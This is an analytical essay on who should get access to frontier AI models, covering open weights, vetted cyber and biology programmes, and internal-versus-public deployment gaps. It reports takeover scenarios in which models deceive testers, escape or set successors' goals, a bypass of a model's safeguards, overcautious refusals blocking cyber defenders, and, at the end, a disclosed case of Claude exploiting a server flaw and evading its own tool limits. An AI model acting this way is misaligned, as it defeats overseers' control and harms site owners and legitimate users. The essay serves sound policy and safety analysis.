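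Howard's accusation that Anthropic is inconsistent is more convincing. Blocking customers may keep less careful developers from catching up, but it does little to slow the overall pace of AI development while the leading lab uses the same model for its own research. Anthropic could answer that a lab that stops alone gives the lead to someone else. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among 1,324 employees of frontier companies who in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. That request is consistent with this answer, but a lab should still measure how much its own use of the model speeds up development.

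Howard's claim about power is also more convincing than his claim about pace. His rule would narrow the gap between the leading lab and the rest, while Anthropic's limits tend to widen it.

### Strengthening defences instead of restricting access

Wide access is reasonable only if society can cope with the misuse it allows. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should rely on resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Some of the measures they propose would help however AI develops: early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, legal protection for outside researchers, and incentives for defenders to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would also promote competition, partly through open models, and make AI widely available for defence.

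They reject the alternative, "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear arms control for limiting how many actors have a technology. They consider it hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build strong models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. A May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, while AI has no such bottleneck. Amodei disagrees, arguing that China can't build more powerful models than America without American chips. Both could be right, since a chip shortage may stop a country from taking the lead without stopping criminals from getting last year's capabilities.

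Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restriction makes society brittle. If the main defence is that few people have a capability, one stolen file or one cheaper training method can defeat it. When thousands of applications depend on the same few models, attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only their researchers can study those models in depth.

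Their best example comes from software security. "Fuzzers", programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download a fuzzer, but defenders had the advantage of knowing their own systems, and fuzzing became a standard way to make software safer. The two authors acknowledge that such transitions can be painful, as in the early days of the internet, when 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. They also accept that restricting the strongest models might help for a short time, but only if defenders use that time.

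Advocates of wide access would put the barriers to a biological attack at the later stages, when an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders better, governments could track dangerous materials, and trusted experts could look for gaps. These measures would work whether the attacker learned from a textbook or a chatbot.

The plan works only if somebody carries it out, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that Washington has done little so far. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. A hospital with outdated software gains nothing from a programme that Congress could have funded but did not. The argument for open release is therefore much stronger where the defences already exist than where they are only possible.

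AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the view that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict limits will hold back its progress. If AI improves faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, defenders will have less time at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open releases could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a government that changed course could stop only future releases.

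### Misuse that can't be undone

In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, his reply to the industry letter, Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he doubts that wide access to dangerous models always helps defenders more than attackers. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case.

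The letter's signatories admit that a developer loses control of a model's weights once they are public, but reply that closed models can also leak or fail, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. This reply is strong for software, because an AI that finds a security flaw can often help fix it, and a company can send the fix to millions of machines within days. It is much weaker for a pandemic, because people still need to be vaccinated even when a virus is better understood.

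For biology, supporters of open weights have to rely on the practical obstacles to an attack. The Mythos 5 system card gives them some support. In a test of chemical weapons planning, model-assisted plans looked plausible on paper but still ran into problems of scale that the model couldn't solve. But the card also warns that without its safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that it could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons. Anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards.

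Scott Alexander gives a different reply in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He is neutral on open weights, but thinks they could decide whether people enter the age of AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He also expects society to get a warning before a catastrophe. He argues that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, after a small one. Before AI makes bioterrorists a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, and most of them are very bad at it. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. If an AI-assisted anthrax mailing killed two people, he expects the government would panic and ban everything. He therefore sees little point in using political capital on a ban now.

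He doesn't apply this reasoning to a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would try to hide its intentions until it could win. And he acknowledges a strong counterargument on bioterrorism, namely that attacks are so rare, and progress so fast, that there may be no small attack in between. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the pace. Going from twice as effective to about a thousand times takes nine doublings. Suppose that serious attempts happen at random, on average once every two years:

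| Time for AI's help to double | Time from twice to about 1,000 times as effective | Chance of no attempt in between |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 11% |
| 2 months | 1.5 years | 47% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that Alexander's warning is fairly dependable only if progress is slow or attempts are frequent. He expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and the higher frequency would improve the odds of a warning. He also thinks a wave of hacking would alarm governments before any biological attack did. That is plausible, though a government frightened by hacking might restrict only models that are good at hacking.

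A warning also has to come early enough to act on. An attacker needs time to plan, so by the time of the first small attack, people may already have downloaded models much stronger than the one the attacker used. A ban would not remove those copies. Alexander's argument therefore requires that the best open models at the time of the warning still can't help anyone cause a catastrophe, which he doesn't claim to show. He says he accepts some risk of billion-dollar hacks and anthrax deaths, and he expects open weights to be banned eventually. But he thinks the benefits of open weights are large enough that supporters deserve the chance to prove him wrong.

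Amodei would instead require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and base release decisions on the results. Supporters of open weights could accept this for most models, and the letter asks for protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". The two sides would still disagree about a model that seemed likely to help create a pandemic weapon but had not yet harmed anyone. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes very little sense when the harm could be a pandemic, though it is reasonable for lesser harms such as a stolen database.

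OpenAI's products and Konwinski's commons can handle such a model more easily. OpenAI can block dangerous requests and change the rules when it learns of a new threat, but this leaves OpenAI in control. A commons could let researchers study the model on its own machines without publishing the weights. It would then have to decide which researchers to trust, which would make it a gatekeeper too, although it would answer to more people than a single company's owners.

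## The case for access limited to vetted users

Supporters of vetted access think some capabilities are too dangerous to offer to everyone but too useful to withhold entirely. They argue that a few capabilities would let a small group do enormous harm, and that among millions of users somebody will want to. Filters on a public model reduce this risk but sometimes fail. Many of the same capabilities also help defenders, who can repair weaknesses if they get the model before attackers do. Supporters therefore say a lab should check who its users are, start with the most important defenders, and widen access as the danger falls.

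The argument also assumes that a lab can tell defenders from attackers. Most of the practical difficulties come from this assumption.

### The argument from catastrophic misuse

The best-known philosophical source for this argument is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Most people never would, but a few would do it out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice "the apocalyptic residual".

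Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon. If 10,000 people can build one, there is about a 1% chance that any of them would use it. If 100 million can, we should expect about 100 attackers. A public model that taught the necessary skills could greatly increase the number of people able to build one. Vetting is meant to keep that number low and to screen out people with bad motives.

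A sufficiently destructive attack can threaten civilisation even if it is hard to carry out. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if a small nuclear device took five semi-skilled people a year to build. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. No AI-assisted hacking has come close to that, so his argument supports restricting biological capabilities much more than hacking ones.

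Bostrom leaves open whether there is a technology that would, by default, destroy the civilization that invents it. The economist Robin Hanson, in his Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, replies that he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also worries that people make bad policy when they focus on extreme and unlikely cases. That worry is a fair objection to the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom thinks a general defence would require, but a weaker objection to an identity check for a few functions of a commercial product.

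Bostrom also suggests narrower measures that resemble vetted access. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. But his nuclear story is also a warning to supporters of restriction, because even if a government bans the research and keeps its own work secret, scientists elsewhere rediscover it. A lab that restricts a model should likewise expect to gain time rather than permanent safety.

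*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) turns this concern into a policy of nonproliferation, modelled on efforts to keep uranium and chemical weapons ingredients away from terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips, stop smuggling, and prevent theft of the strongest models' weights. AI companies would detect and block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens. Vetting customers is part of blocking malicious use, but it works only if the weights are secure, because anyone who steals them can run the model without being vetted. The paper classes training a model to refuse harmful requests as a "tame" technical problem, but checking customers' identities as a "wicked" one, in which each solution can create new difficulties.

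Filters that treat all users alike can fail to stop misuse and also block legitimate work. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch. Meanwhile, many cyber defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's security team couldn't use frontier models to respond, as Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio described in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. A lab that vets users can keep strict filters for people it doesn't know and loosen them for a hospital's security staff, provided the staff get approval before an emergency.

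The case for giving defenders a head start is strongest in software. In an Anthropic test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Attackers and defenders with such a model can search the same code, but attackers can't use a flaw against anyone who has installed the maker's fix. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) called the restriction a reasonable trade-off, although it left him without access.

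### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with 11 outside partners. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia run or supply much of the world's computing, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose participants mainly by how many people depend on their software, so that each repair would protect as many people as possible.

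Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, or roughly $2 million per organisation if shared equally. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days. It aimed to release models of this class widely, but planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

Demand quickly outgrew this arrangement. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had lobbied Anthropic for access for two months, and that the company had just extended it to more than 200 companies and governments. Claude Fable 5 then gave the public the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with filters that block some of the security work open to approved Mythos users.

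In August, Anthropic added a way for business customers to benefit from Mythos 5 without direct access. They could have the model scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they couldn't give it instructions of their own. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users steer the model directly. A customer who receives only a patch has far less opportunity to ask for an attack. The patch can still reveal the flaw to an attacker who studies it, so users need to install repairs quickly.

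The October expansion of the Cyber Verification Program replaced selection by invitation with an application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids, and the most severe techniques |
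| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| What applicants must show | Identity and a description of their work | Proof of an established testing team or firm, and background checks | Authority to test such systems, and why Red Team Access isn't enough |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
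| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without a new review for current models. At every level, Anthropic keeps records of use, requires extra account security and forbids activities such as extortion and the mass destruction of data. It can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence.

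### How OpenAI's programmes differ

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, two months before Glasswing. OpenAI then added verification levels that unlocked progressively stronger tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's decision to admit only about 40 organisations. Since August, approved defenders have had two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from a general model, while Daybreak Red also offers models OpenAI trained specifically for security work.

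The two levels differ greatly on the most sensitive tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, such as getting around a login system. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the outer filters made little difference because Sol is also trained to refuse these requests. The specialised model refuses so little that preventing misuse depends heavily on checking and monitoring its users.

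OpenAI lets both individuals and organisations apply for either Daybreak level, whereas Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access. OpenAI was more cautious with the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would give the most advanced abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and then to Daybreak Blue users.

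The two companies also treat some government work differently. OpenAI counts defence organisations and law enforcement among its 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. Anthropic said in an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it would be more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, since they might pass on the capabilities or use them for other purposes. Deciding who counts as a defender is partly a political judgement and is much harder than verifying an applicant's identity.

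OpenAI also makes the final decision about its own programme. According to its help page for *Trusted Access for Cyber*, neither a purchase nor a contract guarantees access to the specialised models. Under the *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, OpenAI can end a customer's access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. Neither lab's published rules offer an appeal to anyone outside the lab.

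OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has stricter entry conditions. It helps scientists with tasks such as planning experiments and interpreting genetic data. It launched in April for approved organisations in the United States, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says eligible organisations worldwide could apply from September. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, an applicant for the original preview had to do research with a clear public benefit, name a person responsible for safety and guard against misuse by its own staff. OpenAI told refused applicants only that they might be eligible later.

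### Three applicants

Suppose a hospital software company with 12 employees, a foreign central bank and an independent security researcher each apply to Anthropic in December 2026.

The software company has a fair chance of getting Defense Access. It needs a business registration, a description of its security work and strong account security, and it could have an answer in two days. If approved, it could use Mythos to analyse malware and check whether suspected flaws in its own product are real. It would probably have had no chance under Glasswing's original rule, because few people outside its customers' hospitals depend on its software.

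Red Team Access would be much harder for the company to get. An in-house team needs evidence such as a recognised security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year, and a firm of 12 people probably has no such team. It could hire outside testers, but they would need their own approval to use Claude for clients. The company might ask OpenAI for help with the cost. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, mainly for water systems, local governments, community banks and other defenders with small budgets. A commercial supplier to hospitals might qualify, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* does not guarantee applicants funding or a model.

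The central bank should also be able to get Defense Access if Anthropic can verify it and trusts its legal environment. But testing the system that transfers money between banks would require Specialized Access, which involves a review that includes the US government. Under the October rules, the risk that someone could force an approved organisation to hand over its access also counted. A central bank is part of a state, so this risk depends heavily on the country. A US ally's central bank would probably be approved eventually, but a rival's probably would not.

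This vetting makes sense if the aim is to keep dangerous tools from hostile governments, but it also means that a foreign government helps decide how well the bank can test its own payment system. The bank may get a lower level of access while it waits, but the final decision has no deadline, and the bank has nowhere else to appeal a refusal. After the June order against Fable 5, it would be sensible for the bank not to rely on a single American supplier.

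Independent researchers have the easiest application, which requires a paid subscription, a photo ID, a description of their work and perhaps a live selfie. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. But individuals can't get Red Team Access from Anthropic, however skilled they are, so they might do better to apply for Daybreak Red. The programme may be no help to researchers who study AI safety instead of software security, because it loosens only the hacking safeguards.

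### Objections to labs choosing who qualifies

A company that gets a model months before its competitors can find more flaws and build better security products. Glasswing gave that advantage to CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were already among the largest security companies. Axios called the labs "kingmakers" and noted that selective access also lets them make money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

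Open applications reduce this problem, since a smaller security company can now apply under published criteria and try OpenAI if Anthropic refuses. But a company allowed to use Mythos internally may not sell products built on it without separate permission. Anthropic's own code scanner began using Mythos 5 on August 21. More than six weeks later, Anthropic was still not reviewing general applications from companies that wanted to build such products, although selected partners had started work. It has since begun to accept applications for products whose customers can't direct the model. A lab that sells security software while deciding which rivals may use its best model has a conflict of interest. Anthropic may have had good safety reasons for the delay, but rivals had no independent body to complain to.

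Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation, bringing together companies and governments, might eventually be the best place for large projects of this kind. It could also hear appeals. It would be slower and would have to see sensitive details about applicants, but it would have no products of its own to protect. Until it exists, a lab could at least give outside products access on the same conditions and from the same date as its own.

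Selecting partners by importance can also leave out organisations that attackers are likely to target. A flaw in Linux can affect billions of devices, so it makes sense to repair it before a flaw in one company's appointment system. But attackers look for weak defences, and they may find a small hospital easier to extort than Microsoft. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argued that some fifty companies can't replace the expertise of the whole research community. Mythos is probably weaker on medical devices, regional banking software and old industrial systems because it has seen less of their code. An attacker who knows such a system well could make up for that weakness, and the people best placed to defend the system may not work for any of the chosen companies.

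The labs have responded with money as well as wider access. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI aims for defenders to use its $1 billion within six months. Credits help maintainers who can't afford to scan their projects. They are less help to those who already get more reports than they have time to handle, such as Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl. Willison quotes him saying that he spends hours a day on AI-assisted security reports, many of them good. Safety researchers have a stronger complaint, because many of them need permission to study the model itself, which neither fund is meant to provide.

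The public also can't easily judge whether a restriction is necessary. A post on Schneier's blog compared Anthropic's evidence to a highlight reel. The company reported that security contractors had reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's findings and agreed with its severity rating in 89% of cases, but it didn't report how often the model flagged sound code as flawed. A model that finds a thousand real flaws in a thousand reports is much more dangerous than one that produces a million reports to find the same number. The security company Aisle also reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, publicly available models.

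Aisle's result doesn't show that Mythos was ordinary, because recognising a flaw when you know which examples to look for is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code. Outsiders could also check some of the claims. Willison traced a repair in the OpenBSD operating system to code that was about 27 years old, as claimed, and experienced maintainers were independently reporting a sudden improvement in AI-written bug reports. This evidence makes it very likely that the danger was real, but it doesn't show how large the danger was or whether approving 50 organisations was better than approving 500.

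Schneier's blog called for independent audits under internationally coordinated rules, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. None of this would require general release. A lab could publish false-alarm rates without describing any unrepaired flaw, and auditors could work on the lab's machines. The funding matters because a university team with permission to use a model can't check the lab's claims if it can't afford to run it. The money should come from someone other than the lab, since researchers who depend on a company's credits may hesitate to criticise it.

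### Why biology may need different rules

The case for giving defenders a head start depends on their ability to remove the weakness, which may take days in software but years in biology. A lab can therefore loosen a restriction on hacking abilities once defenders have repaired the most important systems, but it may have to keep a restriction in biology until better defences exist, such as reliable screening of DNA orders.

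Approving the wrong person could also do far more harm in pathogen research than in hacking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab approves 50,000 users and one in 10,000 is an attacker, so five get in. If each causes $20 million of damage through hacking before the lab notices, the total is $100 million, and the honest users' security repairs could easily be worth more than that. If one of the five instead causes a pandemic that kills a million people, very few benefits could make up for it. A check that is good enough for hacking tools may therefore be far too weak for pathogen research.

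AI companies also have good reason to approve institutions instead of individuals in biology. Someone who works with dangerous pathogens should have a secure laboratory, trained colleagues and an employer who can be held responsible, whereas a security researcher can do valuable work alone with a laptop. GPT-Rosalind's conditions follow this logic. Anthropic also keeps its biology safeguards on at every level of the Cyber Verification Program, so users approved to test a power grid's security don't get help with dangerous pathogens.

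But rules that cover too much of biology will delay medicine. OpenAI notes that a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from choosing a biological target to US approval, and most of that work involves nothing that could start a pandemic. An independent biologist can't apply for GPT-Rosalind, though anyone can use OpenAI's free plugin, which connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. A better rule would leave most biology open to the public and restrict the few steps that make a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread. For those steps, AI labs should keep some safeguards even for approved institutions, because an employee there could be an attacker.

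## The case against a gap between internal and public models

While a lab delays a model's release to vet customers or improve its filters, its staff can keep using the model, including to build the next one. Some safety researchers think the most dangerous use of a very capable model happens inside the lab, and that delaying release may therefore do more harm than good unless the lab also delays development and internal use.

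METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public before anyone outside the lab can use it. Thieves might steal the weights, employees might misuse the model, or the model might pursue goals that nobody gave it. Testing just before sale works for a toy's choking hazards, because the customer's child bears most of the risk, but it comes too late for these dangers. METR therefore wanted labs to test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI ran such checks on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic's took only a day, while the public waited more than three months for a model of that class.

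### Why the decisive step may come before release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the fullest version of the argument. In outline:

1. A lab's staff start using a model that can do AI research on its own, but the lab doesn't release it.
2. The model builds a more capable successor and, because it does most of the work, largely determines the successor's goals.
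3. The lab releases the successor. If it is able and inclined to seize control from humans, it does so. Otherwise the lab uses it to build another model, and the cycle repeats.
4. By the time a model that could take over is ready for release, its goals are therefore already set, and people will probably fail to stop it.

Safety work should therefore focus on the moment when staff first let a model automate AI research. The post applies the same reasoning to models with goals no human wanted and to models that serve a handful of people.

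In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, for example, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, that doesn't share its makers' aims. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030, years after the chance to prevent it has passed.

A lab could try to break the chain at the end by withholding a model until it is safe. According to the post, this probably would not work. A superhuman model might pretend to be safe or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. Competition might push the lab to release such a useful model anyway. The model could also escape, or a thief could copy it. The earlier model is weaker, so it should be easier to stop, but only if testers can still catch it deceiving them.

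The argument depends mostly on its second step, which holds only when automation is nearly complete. As long as people choose the training goals and examine the results, a model could pass on its own goals only by sabotaging their work unnoticed. How close labs are to near-complete automation depends on how much current models speed up research, which is disputed.

In a footnote, the post proposes that labs release models that can fully or almost fully automate AI research before using them that way. Suppose a lab finishes such a model in January and needs until April to test it.

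| Policy | Staff start using it for AI research | The public gets it | Time in which only the lab benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay release only | January | April | 3 months |
| Delay both | April | April | None |
| Release first | May | April | None |

Under the last policy, customers would have a month to discover bad behaviour in ordinary office work before the model helped train anything. The post acknowledges that internal use might also help a lab judge whether a model is trustworthy, but favours learning this where mistakes do less harm.

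The post also argues that wide release lets people see what AI can do and gives them time to react, makes power less concentrated, and gives outside safety researchers better tools and better models to study. It says schemes such as Project Glasswing probably don't offer most of these benefits, because a few dozen partners can't make a whole society aware of what is coming.

### Criminals and rival labs

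Release also helps people who want to do harm. The post rates the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models as quite low and argues that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos Preview soon after training it. It acknowledges that later models may be more dangerous. It predicts that delaying them would reduce misuse in the short term, leaves the effect over the next one to five years open, and argues that delay would probably make things worse in the long run. One reason is that the worst weapons may be ones that a future superintelligence invents, in which case how well society handles the whole transition matters more than any particular defence against today's germs.

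This reply is weak for biology. Early release would mean accepting a higher risk of a pandemic soon in exchange for an uncertain advantage against weapons that nobody has invented, and the post doesn't show that early release would provide that advantage. The post is more convincing when it points out that a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering many defenders. Claude Fable 5.2 was released with roughly this kind of filter. A filtered release still shows the public most of what a model can do, though it hides some of the abilities that society most needs to know about.

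The post takes seriously the opposite strategy of keeping the gap wide on purpose, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. That would cost a great deal of revenue and require years of discipline. If the policy broke down, the public would get several steps of progress at once, with little time to prepare.

Faster research by rivals is "plausibly the biggest downside" of release, according to the post. Other labs could use the model in their own research or distil it, so very powerful AI would arrive sooner and the leading lab would have less time to be careful. The author guesses that the benefits outweigh this harm but doesn't estimate the size of either. The author suggests filters that block frontier AI research, but this remedy is a problem for the argument because it leaves open the most dangerous gap, the one in AI research, and obstructs outside safety researchers.

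Filters would work better if the lab also refrained from using the model for research while outsiders studied it, because nobody would get the speed-up during that time. But once the lab began its own research with the model, its staff would again have something that customers lacked. Without filters, a lab that was the only one to follow the release-first rule would help its competitors. In the example above, a rival could start using the model for AI research in April, a month before the lab that built it. Jeremy Howard's proposal that the leading lab restrict itself has a similar weakness. Release-first is therefore sensible if all frontier labs adopt it, but risky for a lab that does so alone.

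Another political argument for delaying release is that it might lead to delays inside labs too. The June order against Fable 5, for example, briefly kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the model. The post accepts that release delays could have this effect, but asks people who support them for that reason to admit it, at least to themselves.

### Secrecy and the seizure of power

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, had made a related case a year earlier in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He considered who would make the decisions in a lab that had secretly built AGI, by which he meant AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected the lab's leaders to use the system to automate their research while hiding it for fear of a public backlash, faster competition and a government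 shutdown.

Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expected the leaders to tell the president early, because a president who knows the secret will see a whistleblower as a traitor, while one who doesn't might shut the project down.

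Staff can usually find and repair an ordinary fault. But a single fault could be catastrophic if a system more capable than its makers tries to hide it, and Kokotajlo expects hurried, automated research to produce at least a few such faults. He thinks a secret project would most likely end with overseers trusting a superhuman AI that has the wrong goals.

If the AI does obey its overseers, they have extraordinary power over everyone else. Someone who wants to seize a country normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse. A group with exclusive use of AI that can plan, hack and run organisations would need the cooperation of far fewer people. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger. Kokotajlo thinks such power could tempt decent people too. Leaders who had taken reckless risks might fear being put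 on trial if they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid it.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would fuel a race that the least careful developer would win. He now thinks rivals will race as hard as they can anyway, and that foreign governments will learn the secrets before the public does. The Manhattan Project, he notes, hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He still doesn't want terrorists to have the weights. Instead, labs whose models reach certain test scores would:

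- publish the best results of their internal models
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model that staff are using
- maintain a public "safety case", a document arguing that the lab is not endangering anyone
- let employees criticise that document in public without asking permission

Events in 2026 only partly fit his prediction of secrecy. He guessed that labs typically waited three to nine months after first having a new capability to announce it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after giving it to staff and described its dangers at length. In September, OpenAI announced that a still-unreleased model stronger than Astra had found a proof of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Labs that need investors have good reason to publicize their models' abilities.

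But a lab can announce a theorem its model proved without disclosing how that model behaves when used to develop its successor. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

One person replying to Kokotajlo's post raises a more basic objection, arguing that whoever sets a superintelligence's goals will hold the power, whether or not the public knows about it. On this view, a lab that tells the government may just hand that power to the president. Publicity does give legislators, courts and employees a chance to object, but it isn't enough unless someone can overrule the people in charge. Giving 10,000 researchers access also risks leaks. If one in 1,000 passed the model's answers to a competitor, ten people would be leaking. Kokotajlo thinks labs and officials exaggerate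 the harm from leaks, because the main foreign rivals will already know most of the information.

### The same models for outside researchers

*Model access for third-parties* argues more narrowly that outside safety researchers, auditors and others working to make AI go well should have the same models as lab staff, whatever happens to public access. It lists many candidates, including METR, the UK's AI Security Institute, academic labs, forecasters and people who build defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, though access for just three to five of them might bring most of the benefit.

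The argument is that AI will soon do much of the work in research. Outsiders with the best models could then spend billions of dollars on AI labour, and the author thinks equal access might help them more than having ten times as many staff. Donors could probably pay for this if labs charged no markup. One reply adds that most good safety research will probably happen outside the leading lab when it matters most, because nobody knows in advance which lab will lead. Even a safety researcher at a frontier lab today should therefore want outsiders to have access.

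Labs have made more progress on letting outsiders study their models than on letting them use the models for their own work. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let METR evaluate a version without safeguards. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting a team of independent evaluators with "employee-like access", much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that these evaluators will come from several organisations and see what the company's internal risk teams see. That should make it much harder for Anthropic to hide a problem. But the evaluators' job will be to check on Anthropic, so this won't help an academic who wants to use its strongest model to develop a new safety method.

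*Model access for third-parties* doubts that equal access will happen by default, partly because the obstacle keeps changing. Its author first expected labs to worry about outsiders' security. Then Anthropic chose Glasswing partners for the importance of their software, so a safety group with perfect security would still not have qualified. Soon after, the government's order made citizenship the obstacle. Research groups can't prepare for a requirement that nobody has announced. The author was drafting a follow-up with the working title "I can't think of good interventions for ensuring third-party model access".

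Outsiders may also be too polite to the labs. In the replies, one participant defended evaluators who don't disclose their special access, since disclosure might lead other groups to pester the labs for the same. Another answered that a lab can easily say no, and that safety groups shouldn't make the labs' arguments for them. The second view is more convincing, because if evaluators keep quiet about what they can't see, the public may take their silence for approval.

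One reason to be more hopeful is that, as models become more dangerous, labs will want security controls that work even if an employee turns out to be a spy. The same controls would make it easier to give outsiders access.

### Harm to outsiders before release

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) discloses several cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways Anthropic hadn't intended. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

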